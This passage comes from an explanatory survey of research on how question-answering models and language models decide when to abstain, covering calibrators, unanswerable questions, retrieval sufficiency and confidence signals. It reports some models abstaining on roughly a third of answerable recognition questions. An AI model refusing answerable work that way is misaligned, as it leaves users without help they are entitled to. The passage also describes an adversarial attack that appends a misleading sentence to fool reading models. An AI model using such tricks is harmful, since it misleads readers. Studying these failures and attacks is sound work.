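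This can be reconciled with the 2021 result, where a generic text embedding did well, because the training data differed. Zhang and colleagues trained their calibrators on two datasets at once, so a calibrator that could recognise the dataset already had some information about the chance of an error. The raw-text calibrator was trained only on SQuAD, so it had no such difference to learn, and without the probabilities it had little other information to use.

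On the other tasks, results on unfamiliar data varied more than Varshney and colleagues' phrase "negligible improvement" suggests. For language inference, the calibrator lowered the area by 0.9, 2.3 and 1.2 points with three different training sets. Dropout lowered it from 31.7 to 23.6 for a model trained on pairs of questions from Quora, but raised it slightly in two of the three language inference cases. No method won everywhere, so "consistently" is fair, but whether "considerably" is fair depends on the task.

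One of the larger gains shows how a very simple feature, the model's predicted label, can help a calibrator. On a set of dialogue sentences, the base model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, 91% when it predicted a contradiction and 76% when it predicted neither. The calibrator, which had the predicted label as an input, nearly halved the area on familiar data, from 7.36 to 3.88. Span selection has no equivalent feature, because each passage has its own set of possible answers.

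### How far the two results conflict

The 2022 test differs from the 2020 one in two ways that put the calibrator at a disadvantage. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on data from the base model's own domain. They also tested on each unfamiliar dataset separately and averaged the results, whereas Kamath and colleagues mixed each one with SQuAD questions.

The second difference can hide the calibrator's entire advantage. In the earlier invented example of 200 questions, the calibrator doubles coverage on the mixture but ranks the questions within each domain exactly as MaxProb does, so the gain would not show up in any average of separate tests on each domain.

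The 2020 experiment and the later version by Xie and Wang both showed almost no gain on unmixed data. The 2022 calibrator's improvement of 0.8 on unfamiliar questions is, if anything, better than those results would suggest.

It is less clear how much the training data mattered, because a calibrator trained on SQuAD alone gained a good deal on the mixture in the first of those experiments and very little in the second. The lack of a mixture in the 2022 comparison is probably the more important difference, but nobody has rerun that comparison with one.

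Even so, the 2022 result means that a developer whose users nearly all ask one kind of question would do better to use the computing time for dropout.

### Passages written to mislead

An adversarial passage contains text that someone inserted to cause an error. Jia and Liang, two of the three researchers behind the 2020 experiment, devised such an attack in 2017. It ends a SQuAD passage with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. If the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", the added sentence might be "Magnetism causes confetti to fall." The right answer is still "gravity", but a model that relies on matching words may pick "magnetism", possibly with high confidence.

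The attack is hard for a calibrator because the attacked passage is about as long as other SQuAD passages and most of its text is ordinary. Zhang and colleagues tested some calibrators trained on such attacks and others trained on 6,000 ordinary questions from six datasets. Their coverage at 80% accuracy on attacked passages was as follows.

| Calibrator's inputs | Trained on attacked passages | Trained on ordinary questions |
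|---|---|---|
| 2020 features, including dropout | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| Embedding only | 35.6% | 25.3% |
| Embedding, 2020 features and paraphrased passage | 37.3% | 27.5% |

With the 2020 features, the calibrator gained less than a point from training on the attack itself, presumably because lengths and probabilities carry no trace of the added sentence. The embedding does carry a trace, and the calibrator learned to use it from about 800 training examples. However, a calibrator that had never seen the attack gained very little from the embedding. The 2020 experiment showed that training on one unfamiliar dataset helps a calibrator with another, but such training helps far less against someone who is trying to cause errors.

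In Varshney and colleagues' table for question answering, dropout and both feature-based calibrators slightly outperform MaxProb on adversarial data, although the paper states that every method failed to match it. That statement fits the other two tasks better. The ordinary calibrator raised the area by 0.6 to 1.2 points on language inference and by 0.3 and 1.1 on duplicate detection. These differences, in either direction, are too small to support a general claim that calibrators make a system more vulnerable.

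### Questions about pictures

The clearest support for the 2020 finding comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a selector, to predict how good the base model's answer was. The selector does the same job as the calibrator, but its inputs are the base model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer.

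The test questions were all familiar, and the size of the gain depended heavily on the accuracy required. For the most accurate of four base models, the selector raised coverage at 99% accuracy from 6.8% to 15.7%. At 80% accuracy it made almost no difference, with coverage of 82.3% under MaxProb and 82.7% with the selector. A comparison at only one accuracy level could therefore be misleading.

Coverage depended on the selector's inputs and its training target. A selector given only the image or only the question had practically zero coverage at 99% accuracy, while one given only the combined representation reached 13.3%. Ten people had answered each question, and an answer that agreed with only some of them earned partial credit. Training the selector to predict this credit gave 12.9% coverage, about twice the 6.5% from training it to predict right or wrong. Reading datasets with several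 accepted answers could supply a similar target, but the reading studies described here all used right-or-wrong labels, adjusted by MaxProb in the graded version.

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) then ran the mixture test in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*. Their unfamiliar questions came from AdVQA, a collection that people wrote to make such models fail. The table compares MaxProb with a selector trained only on familiar questions, for the largest base model.

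| Share of AdVQA questions | Area, MaxProb | Area, selector | Coverage at 90% accuracy, MaxProb | Coverage at 90% accuracy, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.42 | 5.81 | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| 10% | 8.21 | 7.33 | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| 33% | 13.05 | 11.60 | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| 50% | 17.18 | 15.52 | 27.9% | 35.5% |
| 67% | 22.36 | 20.44 | 14.2% | 22.0% |

The selector's lead in coverage grows from 1.5 points with no AdVQA questions to nearly 8 points when they make up half or more. This agrees with the 2020 result, which came from a different task and a different kind of calibrator. No test used AdVQA questions alone, so we don't know whether the lead would shrink in that case, as it did for reading.

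Any calibrator must be trained on questions that the base model has not trained on. Dancette and colleagues also found a way to do this while still training the final base model on the full training set. They divided the training data into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine of them. Each model then answered the questions in the part left out of its training, and the selector learned from the scores for these answers across all ten parts. With 10% AdVQA questions, this selector's coverage at 99% accuracy was 25.4%, compared with 23.5% for the ordinary selector and 1.3% for MaxProb. On the even mixture, though, the ordinary selector was better (5.6% against 3.5%).

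### Do unfamiliar examples help?

The image results go against the 2020 paper on this point. Dancette and colleagues added two sets of known OOD questions to the selector's training data. One set needed outside knowledge, and the other came from blind people asking about their own photographs. Neither adding both sets nor adding only the first made a real difference. On the even mixture, adding both raised the area from 18.97 to 19.08, which is slightly worse, and coverage at 90% accuracy from 26.7% to 26.8%. Adding only the first set gave an area of 18.86.

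The selector's training may have left less to gain. It used 86,000 familiar questions and a rich set of inputs, whereas the 2020 calibrator had 1,600 familiar questions and seven numbers as input. AdVQA questions are also about the same kind of photograph as the familiar ones, so no obvious feature like passage length sets them apart. Dancette and colleagues ran another test with the blind users' questions as the unfamiliar half, using a smaller base model. That model was right less often overall (48% against 59%), but the selector's coverage at 90% accuracy was higher (32.0% against 26.3%). They attribute this to how different those photographs look.

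They also gave the selector the outputs of two outlier detectors, which measured how far an input lay from the training data. The area barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.27. In reading, however, Xie and Wang gave their calibrator the true domain of each question, and coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.7%. Knowing the domain therefore helps somewhat, but current detectors may not identify it reliably enough when the unfamiliar questions look ordinary.

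### Newer models

No published test seems to have repeated the 2020 mixture with a current reading model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes the closest experiment, from October 2026, but its task was different. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, answered TriviaQA questions from memory, without a passage. The experiment compared a learned selector with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. The selector was a copy of the same model, lightly retrained on 8,000 marked answers to 2,000 questions.

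The selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of wrong answers among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Moving the threshold could not have produced both improvements, so the selector ranked answers better.

The improvement did not fully carry over to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages. The experiment scored a right answer as $1-\tau$, a wrong one as $-\tau$ and an abstention as zero, where $\tau$ is the required confidence. At a $\tau$ of 0.85, one mistake cancels more than five right answers. On NQ-Open the selector outscored the model's own estimate but ended below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The selector had learned something about errors that applied to the new questions, but its scores for them were still too high.

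Other recent results have the same gap as the 2022 study. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compares ways of training language models to give better confidence scores, with HotpotQA as the familiar dataset and three others as unfamiliar. Its method had the best score in 22 of 24 comparisons, but each comparison used either a single dataset or the average of all four. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on a model's internal state carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same subject area, but not consistently to other areas.

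### What a fair retest would need

A fair retest would use a current model that answers from a supplied passage, fine-tuned on one dataset so that "familiar" has a definite meaning. Every confidence score would rank the same set of answers. The test sets would range from all familiar questions to all unfamiliar ones, with several mixtures in between, and at least some calibrators would be trained on a different mixture from the one they are tested on. The reading experiments have tested such a mismatch only when either the training data or the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. For example, calibrators trained on SQuAD alone were tested on an even mixture.

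To settle whether unfamiliar examples help, a test would need to train calibrators with and without them on equal numbers of questions, first a few thousand and then many more. People or a reliable grader would have to judge answers by meaning instead of exact match. Besides MaxProb, the comparison should include dropout, or its equivalent for a language model, which did better than the ordinary calibrator in both the 2020 and 2022 tests of question answering.

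The threshold must also be set before anyone sees the test answers. When Dancette and colleagues set the threshold on familiar questions for an error rate of 1%, adding 10% AdVQA questions raised the actual rate to about 1.5% for the largest model, with either MaxProb or the selector. Systems can also abstain too often. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a method that answers only when it can certify an error rate answered no questions when moved from NQ-Open to TriviaQA.

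The most informative new test would hold passage length constant, since the 2020 calibrator lost more than half of its advantage without that feature. The New York Times, Reddit and Amazon questions that Miller and colleagues collected have passages about as long as SQuAD's, and the Reddit and Amazon sets cause large drops in accuracy. If a calibrator still beat MaxProb on a mixture of those sets and SQuAD, its advantage would have to come from something other than passage length.

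## Is abstaining the same as spotting an unanswerable question?

The two tasks are different. A question is unanswerable when the supplied text does not contain its answer. A system should abstain when its base model would get the answer wrong, even if a better reader could find the right one in the same passage. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues found that methods for one task help very little with the other.

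A system can have either reason for not answering, or both:

- **The text holds the answer, but the model gets it wrong.** The precipitation passage with the misleading extra sentence still contains the answer "gravity", but a model may pick "magnetism".
- **The text lacks the answer, but the model gets it right.** An example is the TriviaQA question about several breeds, only two of which appear in its passage.
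- **Both reasons apply.** A paragraph on American wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but never names it. Asked for the treaty's name, a model that must pick a span may choose "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which appears nearby.

The system should withhold the answer about breeds if its answers must be supported by the text, but show it if they only need to be correct.

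### Questions written to look answerable

The question about the treaty comes from SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) asked crowdworkers to write questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type, such as a company if the question asked for a company. The workers also saw the paragraph's original SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

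Many of the unanswerable questions differ from an answerable one by a word or two. For example, one paragraph gives a sea-level projection from a third assessment report, and the question asks for the projection in the fourth. Of 100 questions labelled unanswerable that the team examined, 21 swapped a name, number or date in this way, 20 used an antonym, 9 added or removed a negation, and 7 were actually answerable.

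On SQuAD 2.0, a system scores a point for answering an answerable question correctly or abstaining on an unanswerable one. Always abstaining scores 48.9% on the test set. The best of three systems from 2018 scored 63.4%, compared with 86.9% for people. The same system design had scored 78.6% on the original SQuAD. About half of the wrong answers that both systems and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting answers crowdworkers had identified.

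### The 2020 tests

Kamath and colleagues first trained a base model on SQuAD 2.0 and repeated their main experiment. The table compares the areas under the risk–coverage curves (lower is better).

| Confidence score | Base model trained on SQuAD | Base model trained on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 20.81 |
| Calibrator | 18.47 | 18.38 |

Training on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions made almost no difference to how well the model abstained on unfamiliar datasets. A model trained on such questions learns to spot small mismatches between a question and a Wikipedia paragraph. The unfamiliar datasets were supposed to contain only answerable questions, and the model's errors on them probably came more from long passages and unfamiliar phrasing than from such mismatches.

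The team then tested the reverse, using the base model trained on the original SQuAD and treating a question as unanswerable whenever the confidence score fell below a threshold. With the threshold that gave the highest score on SQuAD 2.0, the calibrator reached 54.0% exact match and MaxProb reached 53.1%. Always abstaining again scored 48.9%.

A rough calculation shows how little that is. The base model answers about 81% of ordinary SQuAD questions correctly, so with a perfect detector of unanswerable questions it would score

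$$0.489 + 0.511 \times 0.81 \approx 0.90$$

The calibrator gained 5 of the 41 points available above the score for always abstaining.

Kamath and colleagues explain both results by how the questions look. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble ordinary ones, but a model trained on the original SQuAD gets all of them wrong because it always returns a span. The model still gets many of the unfamiliar questions in the mixture right, even though they look strange.

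The calibrator's features make the problem worse. Its most useful single feature in the main experiment was passage length, which can't help separate answerable from unanswerable questions because both are asked about the same paragraphs. A tempting answer to an unanswerable question can also get a high MaxProb if it has no close competitor.

Giving a calibrator more information about the question helps a little. Zhang and colleagues trained calibrators on about 800 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and measured how often they correctly labelled the base model's answers as right or wrong. Accuracy was 57.6% with the 2020 features, including dropout, and 62.6% with the embedding and a paraphrase of the question added, so the best calibrator still mislabelled more than a third of the answers. When the training questions came from other datasets, accuracy with the same inputs was only 58.1%.

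### When a search brings back the wrong text

People who use a search engine rarely write deliberately misleading questions like the unanswerable ones in SQuAD 2.0. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) analyzes 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, taken from Natural Questions and a multilingual dataset called TyDi QA. Some were too vague to interpret or rested on a false premise. Others were factual questions whose answers were elsewhere on the web but not in the article paired with them.

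The same failure affects retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search. The model doesn't have to copy a span, so it can abstain by saying that it can't answer. It can also answer from what it learned in training when the documents don't help.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient for a question if they support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer does not have to be true, so documents that contain a mistake can still be sufficient, and a system can judge sufficiency before it knows the right answer.

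To automate the judgment, the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model from Google, instructions and one worked example. The model lists the steps needed to reach an answer, works through them using the documents, and then gives a judgment. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the documents contained the expected answer matched the labels on 81%, but requires knowing the answer in advance.

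Joren and colleagues then had five models answer those 115 questions. The documents were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Abstained, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Abstained, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
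| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models abstained far more often when the documents were insufficient, so they had some ability to recognise the problem. They still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of those questions. The errors in the first column are different because the documents supported an answer, so even a perfect detector of unanswerable questions could not catch them.

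Supplying documents can also make a model too willing to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is desirable, since documents are meant to make more questions answerable. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text, useful or not, makes models more confident.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

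Refusing every question with insufficient documents would be too strict, as would refusing every unfamiliar question, because models can answer some questions of both kinds correctly. On three larger datasets, the strongest models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents. In some cases the models had learned the answer in training. In others, the documents supplied one missing step, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly.

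Joren and colleagues therefore used sufficiency as one of two inputs to a simple classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is wrong. The other input was the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was right. The classifier is in effect a calibrator with sufficiency as a new feature. For open models, they got the estimate by sampling 20 answers to each question and having the model judge repeatedly whether its answers were correct. So many queries would cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those for an answer and its probability together.

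On HotpotQA, adding sufficiency as an input raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy by more than 10 points at the same coverage when the model answered only the questions it was most confident about. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on Musique, a dataset of multi-step questions, the classifier's weight on sufficiency was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so it was usually wrong whether or not the documents were sufficient.

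### A wider test of unanswerable questions

Language models also receive questions without any document, and these can lack an answer in more ways. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, for more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. They cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed fact, or the user's intent is unclear. One question is about a dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram but doesn't include the dog's weight.

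The team counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. A small language model marked the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. The table gives averages for eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable ones |
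|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 trained to reason) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 trained to reason) | 81% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Model size had little effect, since a Llama model with 50 times as many parameters had only slightly higher recall. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its working before it answers, lowered recall by 20 and 28 points in the two direct comparisons, while raising accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

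In one example, a mathematics question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall but omits the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 generates several statements that the length is missing, tries out possible lengths, and then chooses one of the four options. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern more generally, finding that models' internal states indicate that a problem is unsolvable even though their answers do not state this.

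Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite answers. Mathematics training usually gives credit for a correct final answer, and if every training problem has one, guessing is never worse than abstaining. The evidence for a general effect of reasoning is weaker than the 24-point average makes it look, because it comes from only two open models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had about the same recall as the ordinary models, although there was no version without reasoning training to compare it with. On one science dataset, raising o1's reasoning effort from low to medium increased recall from 63% to 78%, but raising the effort to high lowered recall to 60%.

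AbstentionBench uses only the question to determine whether a model should abstain, except for questions about recent events, where this depends on when the model's training ended. Abstaining on an answerable question therefore counts as a mistake even if the model would have got it wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure selective prediction.

### Models from 2026

Newer models abstain at very different rates, and a high rate doesn't show that a model can tell which questions lack an answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a test of eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each model received questions with the correct option present and with a wrong option in its place, and could abstain in either case. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option raised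 abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

*EarthRecord* (2026) gives a better picture of current models, although it uses satellite images instead of text. AI agents in this test answer questions about changes to land over four decades and can reply that the evidence is insufficient. The table compares 36 runs in which that was the right reply with 219 runs on questions that require recognising something in an image.

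| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol almost always recognised insufficient evidence and rarely abstained otherwise. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had perfect recall but also abstained on roughly a third of the recognition questions, mostly without looking at an image. Recall alone would rank these two models first. Some of their abstentions may have prevented wrong answers, but these counts don't measure that.

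### Two scores instead of one

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two reasons for abstaining. Wagner sorted questions into three groups: those the model answered correctly, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. The study covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and gave each one 240 or 300 questions, half of them unanswerable.

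The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Its 1,032 unanswerable questions were collected from websites such as Quora, and three annotators agreed that each had no answer. The answerable ones come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The models received no passages, so "unanswerable" here means that a question has no definite answer, not that a passage fails to provide one.

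Wagner trained simple classifiers on two sources of information. The first was output confidence, the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The second was the hidden state, the model's internal representation at the end of the question, before it had written anything. The table gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is guessing) across the five models.

| Source of information | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
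|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is right but very little indication of whether the question is answerable. The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, rescaled to a common range, show where the groups overlap.

| Score | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
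| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence is about equally low for wrong answers and unanswerable questions, so a developer can't use it to work out which problem the system has. The answerability score clearly separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it is nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

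The near-perfect results for the hidden state are partly due to the dataset. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical, while the answerable ones are factual, and a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise. The word-only classifier reached 0.59 there, and the hidden state fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Output confidence was close to guessing, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was false gave at most 0.67.

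That weaker signal was still useful. When instructed to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones. When Wagner gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions rated most suspicious from the hidden state, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but by these figures the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%. The model also missed more false premises as a result.

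Finally, Wagner tested a rule that answers only if both scores pass their own thresholds:

$$s_{\text{answerable}} \geq \tau_1 \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{correct}} \geq \tau_2$$

The system was allowed to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rule met both limits and kept 12 of the 16 right answers (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a threshold on confidence alone, but 16 answers is a small sample. On three of the five models, the rule failed to meet the limits.

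A single score that combined both kinds of information did slightly better on the same model, keeping 13 of the 16. A developer who only wants to show as many right answers as possible may therefore not need separate thresholds. Separate thresholds are more useful when the system can do more than abstain. If the documents lack the answer, the system can search again or ask the user for a missing detail. If the documents contain the answer but the model is likely to misread them, the system would do better to pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

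## Do large language models know when not to answer?

The answer is only a partial yes. A large language model's probabilities and internal activity contain information about whether its answer is right, and a developer can use this to withhold many of its wrong answers. But a method that learns to predict errors on one dataset often works much worse on another.

If a model hasn't been trained to decline questions it can't answer, its refusals are a poor guide to what it doesn't know. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about older, obscure facts, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals, not uncertainty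 about the answer.

### An open set of answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time instead of picking a span of a passage, so it can produce any text. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000. MaxProb has no exact equivalent for this kind of output. If the model divides its probability among "gravity", "the force of gravity" and "Earth's gravity", each wording looks uncertain even though all three give the same answer.

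Free-text answers are also harder to mark. For *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a person with AI help reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that exact match had counted as wrong. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so 40 in 150 is not the overall rate. Several newer experiments use a second language model to mark the answers.

"Out-of-domain" has no clear meaning for a language model trained on much of the web, and outsiders can rarely inspect its training data. The term does have a clear meaning for the confidence estimator. If a developer fits an estimator on trivia answers marked right or wrong, mathematics problems are out-of-domain for it, even if the language model was trained on them. So a test is out-of-domain if the estimator was not fitted on marked examples from the test's dataset.

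### Four confidence signals

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four signals that each score an answer the model has already written.

The simplest is the answer's own probability, averaged over its tokens:

$$s_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question (with any reasoning the model wrote first) and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets the same score as one whose tokens both have 0.6. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens. The score requires no extra computation, but it is a weak signal. In Kazei's test, right answers averaged about 0.90 per token and all other responses about 0.86, with heavy overlap.

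The second signal comes from asking the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called it P(True). A new prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and the score compares the probabilities of two possible replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models' scores were mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, in tests of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with 20 examples, and on short-answer tasks the scores ranked answers better when the prompt included several of the model's own attempts at the question.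 The worked examples came from the dataset under test, so the 20-example estimator had information about the target domain.

Semantic entropy measures agreement across samples. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. With $p_c$ as the share of samples in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose seven of ten answers to the precipitation question mean gravity, two mean wind and one means evaporation. The entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Because answers are grouped by meaning, different wordings of the same answer don't raise the entropy. Zhang and Wang's version requires ten extra answers per question, plus the comparisons between them. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time also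 gets an entropy of zero.

The last signal is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These are a list of numbers $h$, taken in this case at the last token of the answer. The probe gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from marked answers, so it is a calibrator like the one in the 2020 experiment, but it uses activations instead of seven hand-picked features. It adds almost no computing time, but the developer needs marked answers and access to the model's internals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate probe on each dataset's own training questions, so their probes were already fitted to the target domain, while the other three signals used no marked answers.

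The best signal depends on the kind of error. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several signals on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Across four models, signals from the output, including P(True) and semantic entropy, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Probes of the models' activations reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three other, more ordinary datasets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a probe. A model that has absorbed a misconception gives it a high probability, so its output makes the wrong answer look reliable.

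All the classifiers in that comparison had seen the target dataset, and Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers themselves. Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to find their own samples plausible, so judging supplied answers is probably easier.

Rescaling may not carry over to new questions either. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that training on human preferences makes models overconfident and that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected a preference-trained model on several evaluations.

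### The first test on new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues also ran an early test of whether a model's ability to predict which questions it can answer transfers between tasks. They trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they trained the model to predict two thirds.

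They then used the predictor on other tasks. The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model, first with a predictor trained on TriviaQA only and then with one trained on the first four tasks.

| Task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
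| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor in the first column was trained only on the TriviaQA domain. It beat guessing on every other task, but only slightly on three of them. The GSM8K row is the most useful because neither predictor was trained on that dataset, yet the one with more varied training did clearly better.

The probabilities themselves transferred badly. On LAMBADA, the predictor trained on TriviaQA gave uniformly low probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.431, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%.

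In an example relevant to machine reading, the model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. The predictor that produced these estimates was trained only on questions without articles, so it had learned something about whether a text helps. On TriviaQA, the average estimate also rose when the prompt included a relevant article, and it rose more for short articles. On maths problems, however, wrong hints partly misled the predictor.

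A predictor of this kind may only learn which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model's predictor was somewhat better at predicting that model's successes than the other model's, so at least part of what it had learned was specific to its own model.

### Training the model to abstain

Abstention training, unlike a selector, changes the model's weights so that the model itself writes "I don't know". In TruthRL, a leading method of this kind, the model tries each training question several times and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed $r$ for abstaining.

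With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, so abstaining pays when

$$p < \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining should make the model answer only when its chance of being right is at least 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, and the three versions answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of TriviaQA questions. Training did not teach the model to apply these thresholds, unless it was nearly certain to be right or nearly certain to be wrong on almost every question. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the three versions had coverage within five percentage points of one another. Changing a selector's threshold, by contrast, can produce any coverage without retraining.

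### Splitting risk into two abilities

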